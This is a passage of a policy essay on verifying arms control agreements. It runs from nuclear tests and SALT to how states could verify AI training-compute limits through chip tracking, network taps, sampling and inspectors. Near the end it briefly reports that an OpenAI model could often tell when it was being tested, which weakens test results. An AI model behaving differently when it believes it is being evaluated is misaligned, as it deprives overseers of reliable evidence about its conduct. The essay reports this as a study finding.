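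The treaty did not cause all of this decline, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. Detection also did not deter North Korea, which never signed the treaty and has tested six times. But the network makes it hard for any state to test a sizeable weapon in secret. In AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says it can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world.

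The debate over whether monitoring is adequate is now about smaller explosions. Since 2019 the US State Department has publicly questioned what Russia and China do at their test sites. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing, which they deny, and told the Defense Department to begin tests "on an equal basis". Once the treaty is in force, a suspicious member could request an on-site inspection, but it would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). A government with strong evidence might still lose that vote for political reasons, or decline to reveal the intelligence it needed to win.

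### Satellites counted launchers, so the limits fell on launchers

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted some arms limits and had gained a new way to check them. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) explains that satellite surveillance allowed both countries to rely on "national technical means", their own intelligence equipment, instead of inspections. A missile silo is large and stays in one place, so a satellite could photograph it without anyone entering a Soviet base. The 1972 SALT agreements protected this monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

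Satellite photos could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Engineers had recently learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States put missiles with three warheads each into 550 of its silos, so those silos could launch 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without exceeding the limit on launchers.

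The difficulty of monitoring only partly explains why the agreement left out multiple warheads. The United States was ahead in the technology and did not want to give up its lead, while the Soviet Union wanted to catch up. In 1970 each proposed a ban in a form that the other was almost certain to refuse. Neither government was eager to limit multiple warheads, and the difficulty of counting them gave both a respectable reason not to.

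Arms control can also lead to more spending on weapons that a treaty does not cover. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that American presidents usually need the military's support for arms control and win it by funding other weapons. He quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in 1972 that the government was using the SALT talks to push Congress into heavy additional spending on arms. An agreement can therefore reduce the weapons that satellites can count while adding others that they miss.

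Later treaties narrowed this gap with counting rules. The SALT II agreement of 1979 treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried multiple warheads. Satellites could count the launchers, and negotiators could work out the number of warheads from the tests. Inspections later let each side check the warheads on individual missiles. Some gaps were deliberate. The New START treaty of 2010 counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry many (*Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?*, The New Atlantis, 2010).

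Detecting a violation did not quickly end it. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defences, and encrypted missile test data that SALT II required it to leave readable. Many Americans wanted to abandon these agreements in response, but the two countries negotiated new ones. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet government dealt with the old violations only in 1989, after its leadership and foreign policy had changed.

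Satellites were also little use for monitoring weapons that nobody could recognise from above. *Arms Control and Verification* (2021) reports that remote technology could not verify limits on chemical and biological weapons, and that East and West could not agree on laboratory inspections. The computation inside a data centre presents the same problem.

### Iran kept the deal and the United States left

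The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had some of the most intrusive monitoring that any state has accepted. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had daily access to the main enrichment plant, and they also used electronic seals and an instrument that continuously measured enrichment. Better instruments made it easier for the other parties to accept a deal that let Iran keep enriching some uranium, because those parties could expect to learn quickly if Iran exceeded the limits.

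The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to the deal's contents, including the expiry dates of its limits and its silence on missiles, so more evidence of compliance would not have answered his objections. About a year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. As the deal collapsed, Iran also restricted the inspectors and removed some of their cameras, which reduced the monitoring that had shown it was complying.

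The deal also included a "snapback" procedure meant to make enforcement automatic. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. Under snapback, UN sanctions on Iran would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, unless the council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the council could not block them. Egel and Vaynman praised this design in 2021 because it allowed punishment without anyone having to leave the agreement.

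Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The sanctions returned in late September, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear program. In April 2026, AP reported on a war with Iran that Trump said was necessary to keep the country from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

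Snapback was also one-sided, because it could be used to punish Iran for exceeding a uranium limit, but the deal had no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal. Carnegie Endowment (2010), a US think tank, had already argued that verification matters, but less than political relations and enforcement, because somebody must still deter or defeat a state that breaks the rules.

### Why equipment rules worked on oil tankers

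Monitoring became more effective against oil pollution at sea after governments changed what they required of ships. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pump the oily water into the sea before loading again. Treaty rules from 1954, which governments tightened in 1969, limited how much oil a crew could discharge. But a crew could exceed the limit at night, far from land. Aerial photographs might show the slick without proving which ship had left it, and the country where the ship was registered often had little interest in prosecuting the owner.

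In the 1970s governments added rules that required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and many older ones to have either these tanks or a system for washing out oil residues with crude oil. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared these equipment rules with the discharge limits in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). Crews had widely ignored the discharge limits, but by 1991 well over 90% of large tankers had the required equipment. Many owners had installed separate tanks even though the tanks were expensive and brought no commercial benefit, which is good evidence that the treaty changed their behaviour.

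The equipment rules were easier to monitor because an inspector could see the tanks while the ship was in port. They were also easier to enforce. A shipyard would not build a tanker that could not obtain its certificates, insurers wanted to see those certificates, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked them. The equipment also removed most of the reason to discharge oil. Governments did not need a breakthrough in surveillance because they now regulated equipment that inspectors could see, instead of discharges that crews could hide.

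AI agreements could copy this approach by regulating how companies build and install chips as well as how they use them. Equipment rules would work best if the equipment itself made violations difficult, because an ordinary AI chip can be used for both permitted and forbidden training runs. A separate ballast tank, by contrast, makes a ship cleaner whatever its crew intends.

### Who acts on AI's warnings about methane and fishing?

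The United Nations Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System already uses satellite data and machine learning to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, mostly from oil and gas sites. Staff check the results and notify the government or company responsible. In October 2025 the programme reported that it had sent more than 3,500 alerts about leaks in 33 countries. Governments and companies had responded to 12% of recent alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

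That is a large improvement, but almost nine in ten alerts still went unanswered, and an operator may respond only by explaining what happened, without repairing anything. The low response rate is surprising because operators can often sell the gas they save. Some may lack staff or equipment, as the management school would expect, but few face a penalty for ignoring an alert. Many of their governments have joined the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary collective promise to cut methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030, but it sets no binding target for any one country.

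Fishing vessels present a different problem, because many do not broadcast their positions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Fernando Paolo and colleagues trained neural networks to find vessels in satellite radar images and compared the results with public tracking signals. About three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public tracking data. A missing signal does not prove illegal fishing, since not every country requires small vessels to carry a transmitter.

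Two studies in *Science* in 2025 used similar methods to look for fishing in protected areas. One found little industrial fishing where the law banned it, while the other found industrial vessels in almost half of the coastal protected areas it examined, many of which allow some fishing. This suggests that stricter rules reduce fishing, though governments may also have placed their strictest bans where few people wanted to fish. The studies counted vessels, not fines or arrests, so they don't show how often a coastguard acted on a detection, which still requires a patrol boat to reach the ship and a court to accept the evidence.

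### Did political change matter more than technology?

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman offers a different explanation of when rivals agree to arms control and how much monitoring they accept. She has identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval in a state, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes its rivals less sure of what it wants. In her view, uncertainty can also make a deal possible, although most theories treat it as a cause of conflict.

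The upheaval can have this effect in two ways. A government that is almost certain its rival would cheat won't sign anything. If a new leader then takes over in the rival country, the government may still expect cheating but think that honest cooperation is now possible, so it accepts an agreement with intrusive monitoring, which Vaynman calls "risking". The opposite case is "hedging", in which a government that trusted its rival without a formal agreement becomes less sure after an upheaval and asks for a written one with light monitoring.

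Suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement with an honest rival and loses 8 if the rival cheats. Intrusive monitoring reduces that loss to 3, but the government also loses 1 through spending and exposed secrets. These numbers are invented and do not come from Vaynman's book.

| Chance that the rival is honest | Value without monitoring | Value with intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6.2 | −2.7 |
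| 40% | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 7.7 |

If the government sees a 10% chance that the rival will comply, it refuses any agreement, even if monitoring costs nothing. At 40%, it still thinks the rival will probably cheat, but an agreement with intrusive monitoring is worth having. If that monitoring cost 3 instead of 1, the government would refuse again. The same agreement can therefore need both political change that raises trust and technology that lowers the cost of monitoring. At 90%, intrusive monitoring is not worth its cost, which may explain why friendly states often do without it.

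Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. That September, President Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about how much verification to demand, because they were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in Congress. The two countries signed the treaty in December, and Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides probably helped.

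Changes in Soviet politics also help explain why the Soviet Union stopped resisting intrusive inspections, which better instruments cannot explain. Soviet leaders had resisted them since the 1950s, partly because they feared that openness would weaken their authority at home. Egel and Vaynman report that in the mid-1980s the leadership changed its view of how much secrecy it needed. This may have had less to do with uncertainty than with Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military competition. A hardliner might have created just as much uncertainty without signing any agreement. Vaynman's claim is about averages across many agreements, so one case cannot settle whether she is right.

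The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better explanation for the partial test ban of 1963. Kennedy's arrival in 1961 brought no treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that year. Agreement came after the crisis showed Kennedy and Khrushchev how close they could come to nuclear war. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that today's great powers have shown little interest in arms control partly because they have not had a comparable scare. He adds that the design of verification matters only once governments are open to a deal in principle.

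In a broader comparison, Uppsala University (2026) scored treaties by how intensively they are verified. High-risk treaties scored about 14 points more than low-risk ones on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory, scored 36.5. The analysis attributes such exceptions mainly to politics.

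Domestic change can also end an agreement, as it did with the Iran deal when Trump succeeded Barack Obama, whose government had negotiated it. An opening for an AI agreement might therefore be short. A government cannot plan a change of leadership in a rival country, but it can have monitoring tools ready for one. The Group of Scientific Experts had completed two global trials before the test-ban negotiations began in 1994, so the negotiators did not have to spend another decade finding out whether the system would work.

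## What could states verify about each other's AI development?

Nobody has built a monitoring network for AI like the one seismologists had ready for the test-ban talks, but several research groups have worked out what one would need. Their proposals are easiest to compare when applied to a single agreement, such as the one Daley describes. The United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a stated amount of computation, and carry it out only under monitoring. This would give each side warning of what the other was building, without limiting how capable AI could become. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting one. A country that expected its lead to last would rather keep its runs secret.

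An inspector would have to establish where each country's declared AI chips are, what those chips computed, and whether the country has undeclared chips. The last task is the hardest, because a country could make many accurate declarations and still have a secret data centre.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can train one model across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that the agreement covers that work. They expect AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years, which would make Trump and Xi's understanding on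 military AI hard to check.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about the near term. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But they assume strong political will, and most of the methods they describe still need years of research. Much of the difference between the two reports is about how much access a government would give its rival.

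### How large is a training run?

Satellites and inspectors can find a secret training run only if it needs something big enough to notice. Suppose the agreement's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that on average. One chip then completes

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

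A run at the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, those 29,000 chips need about 41 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 34,000 American homes.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 116,000 | 162 megawatts |
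| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A site for the largest of these runs would need its own substation and extensive cooling equipment, and satellites could observe its construction for months. The hardware for the smallest would fit in about ten server cabinets and use about as much power as a large supermarket. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

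A violator could also make a large run less visible by slowing it down. Over two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 4,000 chips and 5.5 megawatts, so a government willing to wait could use a smaller site than the table suggests. The delay offers some protection, because the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

### What each method offers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully implemented, is meant to provide evidence of compliance without relying on the others. Scher and Thiergart add inspectors who count chips. The table summarises how ready these methods are and what they would require.

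| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, power and customs data | Large undeclared sites and chip shipments | Available now | Intelligence staff and equipment |
| Inspectors who count chips | Missing or relocated chips | Could start immediately | Foreign access to data centres |
| Security features in chips | Where a chip is and what it ran | Some exist, with unsolved security problems | Possible replacement of existing chips |
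| Devices on the network | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips | The devices and trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing time that declared work doesn't explain | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips | Sensors, secure enclosures and trusted computers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Needs little preparation | Protection for staff who speak |

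### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors could do this because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Each government would also declare the chips it already had, and inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moved them.

The count would have to be very accurate. If a country owned a million chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a run at the threshold in about 290 days. Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to count, since inspectors would have to trace them through old sales and customs records.

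States could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. Using several servers narrows down the location. However, if someone extracted the key, another device could reply while the chip was somewhere else. Existing chips would need an extra processor to do this, and Scher and Thiergart think chip security would probably have to improve first.

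A government can collect some evidence without its rival's permission. Satellites can photograph new buildings and measure their heat, while electricity use, customs records and large payments can point to a concentration of chips. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to show only the broad outline of a country's investment in computing. A building that draws 41 megawatts might be a secret AI project, an ordinary cloud data centre or a factory. A violator could also split a training run of that size among six sites of about 5,000 chips, each drawing only 7 megawatts.

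### Checking what the chips computed

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what every chip did. If inspectors can confirm enough of the register, they can show that too little computing time remains for a secret training run.

Suppose a site has 50,000 chips, which gives it 5 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 4.5 million of them, the remaining 500,000 are only 17% of what a threshold run needs. But six such sites would together have enough unconfirmed chip-days for one. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps across the country, because a tolerance that seems reasonable at each site can be too generous overall.

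Inspectors could check the register in several ways. They would get the most complete view from security features inside the chips, which could record what software the chips ran. But a government may not trust a chip designed by a company in the rival country, since the company could have hidden a weakness in it.

Devices outside the chips avoid some of this problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that uses network taps, which copy the data travelling between chips. The tap computes a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The operator keeps the records, and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Later the inspectors choose records at random, and the operator has to feed them into an isolated computer that both sides have reason to trust. The computer repeats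 the work, compares the results and reports only what the parties agreed to disclose.

Random sampling makes this practical. If 1% of the recorded work is secret training under a false description, and the check always detects it, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it. Repeating a thousandth of a declared run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 29 chips for 100 days. Large runs are easier to catch because they leave more records. If the forbidden work is only 0.01% of the records, 300 samples have a 3% chance of finding it, and sampling never finds work that bypassed the taps.

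Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It should take weeks or months to install, using parts already on sale. These are the goals of a working draft, and nobody has shown that a complete system can meet them. It would also need guards or cameras to prevent tampering. Either cheating or a faulty chip could cause a mismatch, so the two governments would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

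Inspectors could make a rougher check with power meters, estimating how much computing a site did from the electricity it used and comparing that with the work it declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power data alone could distinguish permitted from forbidden work if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. Temporary access to the site's code would help, because inspectors could first measure what each kind of work looks like in the power data.

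They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange in training. A group of 128 would need about 62 years to complete a threshold run alone, so a violation would be difficult in the first place. These limits would suit data centres that only serve finished models, since a site permitted to train large ones needs the fast connections.

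Scher and Thiergart also estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the chips' tamper-resistant security processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. More than two years later, the field is still running small trials. The estimate assumed that someone would do the work, as does the five-year figure from Harack and colleagues.

### People who would know about a violation

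Employees can reveal a secret project that no instrument has found, through whistleblower programmes or interviews. Neither method needs new technology, and inspectors in other fields have used both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that how well they work depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal those people are.

If 200 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. A government could reduce both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. AI may also make reports less likely, because a laboratory that leaves more of its research to AI systems needs fewer employees to know what it is doing.

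Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems about as capable as those of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Inspectors would also need to know that the government was using the version that refuses.

Several layers of verification can make up for one another's weaknesses, but only where they all apply. At a declared data centre, three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. A secret site would have none of the devices, so inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If intelligence and whistleblowers each had an independent 20% chance of revealing the site, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 36%, so a secret site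 would remain the easier way to cheat.

### What does AI add?

Much of this system does not use AI for monitoring. Inspectors can count chips by hand, a network tap can compute fingerprints with a simple fixed circuit, and repeating a calculation takes ordinary computing. AI would be most useful for searches that people cannot do quickly enough, especially searches for secret sites.

Suppose an AI system examines satellite images of 20,000 large buildings, two of which are secret data centres. It recognises a secret data centre 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, or about 200. An inspector who visits a flagged building therefore has less than a 1% chance of finding a secret data centre. If a second system searches electricity records with the same accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only about two ordinary buildings will appear on both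 lists. An inspector who visits a building on both lists has a 45% chance of finding a secret data centre.

In practice, the mistakes would often be related. For example, both systems might misidentify a factory with large cooling units and a high electricity bill. Customs records, interviews or a visit could then help to identify it correctly. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines several kinds of information about nuclear programmes for much the same reason.

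AI could also check records continuously. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse sampling, far too many for human inspectors. Much of this screening would be simple comparison, but an AI system could judge cases that need interpretation, such as whether a model's work resembles a use the agreement bans. It might also search company documents for references to undeclared projects.

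Scher and Thiergart think a confidential inspector that could evaluate a secret model would be very useful but would depend on favourable progress in AI. Such an inspector isn't essential for the agreement considered here, because inspectors only have to establish how much computation a run used and whether the operator declared it.

### Trials and government support in 2026

Engineers have started to test parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a separate team can try to defeat it. That team has government funding, controls the test plan and publishes failures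 as well as successes.

These methods have to withstand a hostile state, so testing by people who want them to fail is the right approach. But a rack holds at most a few dozen such chips, while a training run at the threshold uses 29,000. A technique that works on one rack may miss too much, or cost too much, across a country's data centres. Amodo also works in the field it is promoting, and its article reports no results from either trial.

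Interest in verification is growing. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss methods including repeated computation and analog sensors, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. After the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the United States to develop verification technology faster in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but think the government should be able to do it if necessary.

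States could make an agreement without waiting for these tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David says he is not an expert, but his point is persuasive because it is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that a busy one is doing only permitted work. Better verification could therefore let governments agree to ban one kind of computing without giving up the rest.

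### What a compute threshold misses

Even perfect monitoring would only show whether states had declared the runs that exceed the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that choosing technical rules that address the underlying danger is a separate problem. Compute is a convenient measure because chips are physical objects, but the connection between compute and danger is loose and changes over time.

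One reason is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) compares a compute ceiling to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working as a speed limit once engineers build a more efficient engine. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones despite reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

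Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ after about three years and four months, and the power for a 100-day run would fall from 41 megawatts to 4. Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch sites with about 3,000 chips, including many owned by universities and ordinary businesses.

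A threshold also has to define which computation counts. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spend another 5 × 10²⁵ on letting it practise difficult problems. The total exceeds the threshold, but a rule that covers only the initial training would not require the developer to declare it. During practice, much of the computation goes into producing answers, which can look like serving customers, so limits on the connections between chips would do less to prevent this kind of training.

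A model's owner can also make it more useful without further training by giving it more computing time per problem or running thousands of copies at once. A government could stay below the training threshold and still gain a large advantage this way. To cover this, an agreement would have to monitor everyday use of AI, which involves many more customers and military offices than a few large training runs do.

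Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. The threshold still applies to the total, but inspectors have to recognise that the work at those sites belongs to the same model. Some of the sites may be abroad. Daley notes that a real agreement would need cooperation from other countries that host chips or cloud services, so inspections in the United States and China alone would leave a gap.

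Governments could base the rule on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. This would avoid the efficiency problem but depend on tests that may be unreliable. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A compute threshold is cruder, but the model's behaviour can't affect the measurement.

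Cankaya argues that totals such as training compute are not enough to stop secret AI development, and wants the system to capture evidence of each piece of work. Inspectors could then check compliance with many other rules, such as a ban on using unapproved models. But the operator would have to store a detailed record of everything its AI systems did, including work for its customers and its government. Both would want to be sure inspectors could never read it.

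## Can inspection reveal compliance without revealing secrets?

A detailed record of a country's AI work would help inspectors, but it would also show a rival which models the armed forces use and how the leading laboratories train new ones. This transparency-security trade-off can prevent an agreement even when both governments want one and neither plans to cheat. A confidential inspector might ease the trade-off, but only if the inspected government can be sure that only the verdict gets out.

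### Why no level of inspection may suit both sides

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so rarely limit their arms. A state can remove its rival's fear by letting in the rival's inspectors, but they would also learn things the state wants to keep secret.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter a violation (the transparency requirement). It also has to give the monitoring state so little military advantage that it would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). If satellites and spies already provide enough information, the deal exposes nothing new. Otherwise it needs inspectors, and there may be no level of access that meets both requirements.

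Suppose Belmar would break a limit on training compute unless Arvia had at least a two-thirds chance of catching it, and that this chance equals the share of its computing records that Belmar opens. Opening all the records would give Arvia a military advantage worth 10, and opening fewer would give it proportionally less. The agreement is worth 5 to Arvia, so if Belmar opens more than half, Arvia gains more by exploiting the records than by keeping the agreement. Belmar therefore refuses to open more than half, which is too little for Arvia to trust it, and they sign no agreement. If a confidential inspector reduced what the same inspections exposed by a quarter, Belmar could safely open two thirds of its records, just enough for Arvia to trust it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a confidential inspector could make a deal possible even if inspections still exposed some secrets.

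Coe and Vaynman also find that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. In the repeated game described earlier, a deal was not always possible, because a violator kept a full year's gain before anyone responded. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring reveals cheating as soon as it starts, so a violator is no better off militarily than without a deal. Monitoring of AI would have to be just as quick. If a training run finished before inspectors noticed it, the violator would have a model it could copy and keep.

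### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to reach him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

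Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed much of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but the evidence can't support a claim that strong. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have been satisfied with a clean report.

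Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked what it was making. Such inspections had worked in Germany, which had lost the war and could not refuse them. Britain opposed being inspected because inspectors would have seen how low its military supplies were. The Admiralty warned that some supplies had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A government that is behind in AI might likewise refuse inspectors if it thought a rival would press harder after learning how weak it was.

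The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can verify compliance while revealing fewer secrets. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but decided it could not accept its own proposal after considering what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. Its later plan gave inspectors access to one missile factory and used a sensor to check whether each missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor did much of what a confidential inspector would do, by checking one agreed fact and keeping the rest hidden.

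The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending. Domestic opposition and changes of leadership, which Gallagher and Vaynman stress in their histories, could also explain several of the same events.

### What kind of technology is AI?

Inspection is harder when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, because inspectors need to get closer to tell them apart. It is more dangerous when the armed forces and the economy use the technology for many purposes, because inspectors see much that is unrelated to the treaty. These two properties match the record of arms control fairly well across 24 technologies that states have used as weapons.

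| Military and civilian uses | Technology with few uses | Technology with many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, at first without inspectors | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, spacecraft: almost no agreements |

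A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964, when the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch centres. This separation may have helped make the 1972 missile limits possible, along with the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman credit. Spacecraft moved in the opposite direction, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

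This record includes little evidence on the cases most relevant to AI. Only five technologies belong in the bottom-right group, and the only agreement covering any of them, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspections. Researchers also have to judge what counts as "many uses".

AI in general belongs in that group. A model that summarises reports for a bank can do the same for a military commander, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. But the difficulty of inspection also depends on the rule being enforced. A compute threshold applies to every large training run, so inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones, though they would still be inside data centres that serve both. Daley therefore places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An agreement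 on military uses of AI would require inspectors to distinguish military from civilian uses. Governments could instead ban particular acts, such as an AI-run attack on a power grid, and watch for their effects, but they could then respond only after the damage.

### When better analysis makes a deal harder

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman asks which new technologies would help arms control. She first considers whether a technology lets a state see more from outside its rival's territory. Satellites do, and a treaty that relies on them creates no new risk, because they take the same pictures with or without the treaty.

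For monitoring that needs the inspected state's consent, she looks for "demonstrable control", meaning that the state can limit what the equipment collects and confirm that the limit held. Human inspectors offer little of this, because the hosts can confiscate their notes but can't know what they remember. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution is easier to control. Her remaining factor is concealment, which makes agreements harder when it hides violations and easier when it protects unrelated secrets, and most concealment techniques do both.

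By these tests, Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. AI can search satellite images quickly, but it can also help a violator fake them. Governments keep their best algorithms secret, and even the developers of a neural network often cannot explain its results. An inspected state therefore cannot tell what its rival might work out from a given set of data. Vaynman is judging AI that one government runs for itself. A confidential inspector that both governments had examined could make it much easier to demonstrate control over what an inspection reveals.

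Daley worries that a rival could infer secrets from compliance data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model is due. It can also store the data and reanalyse it years later with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems could find in it.

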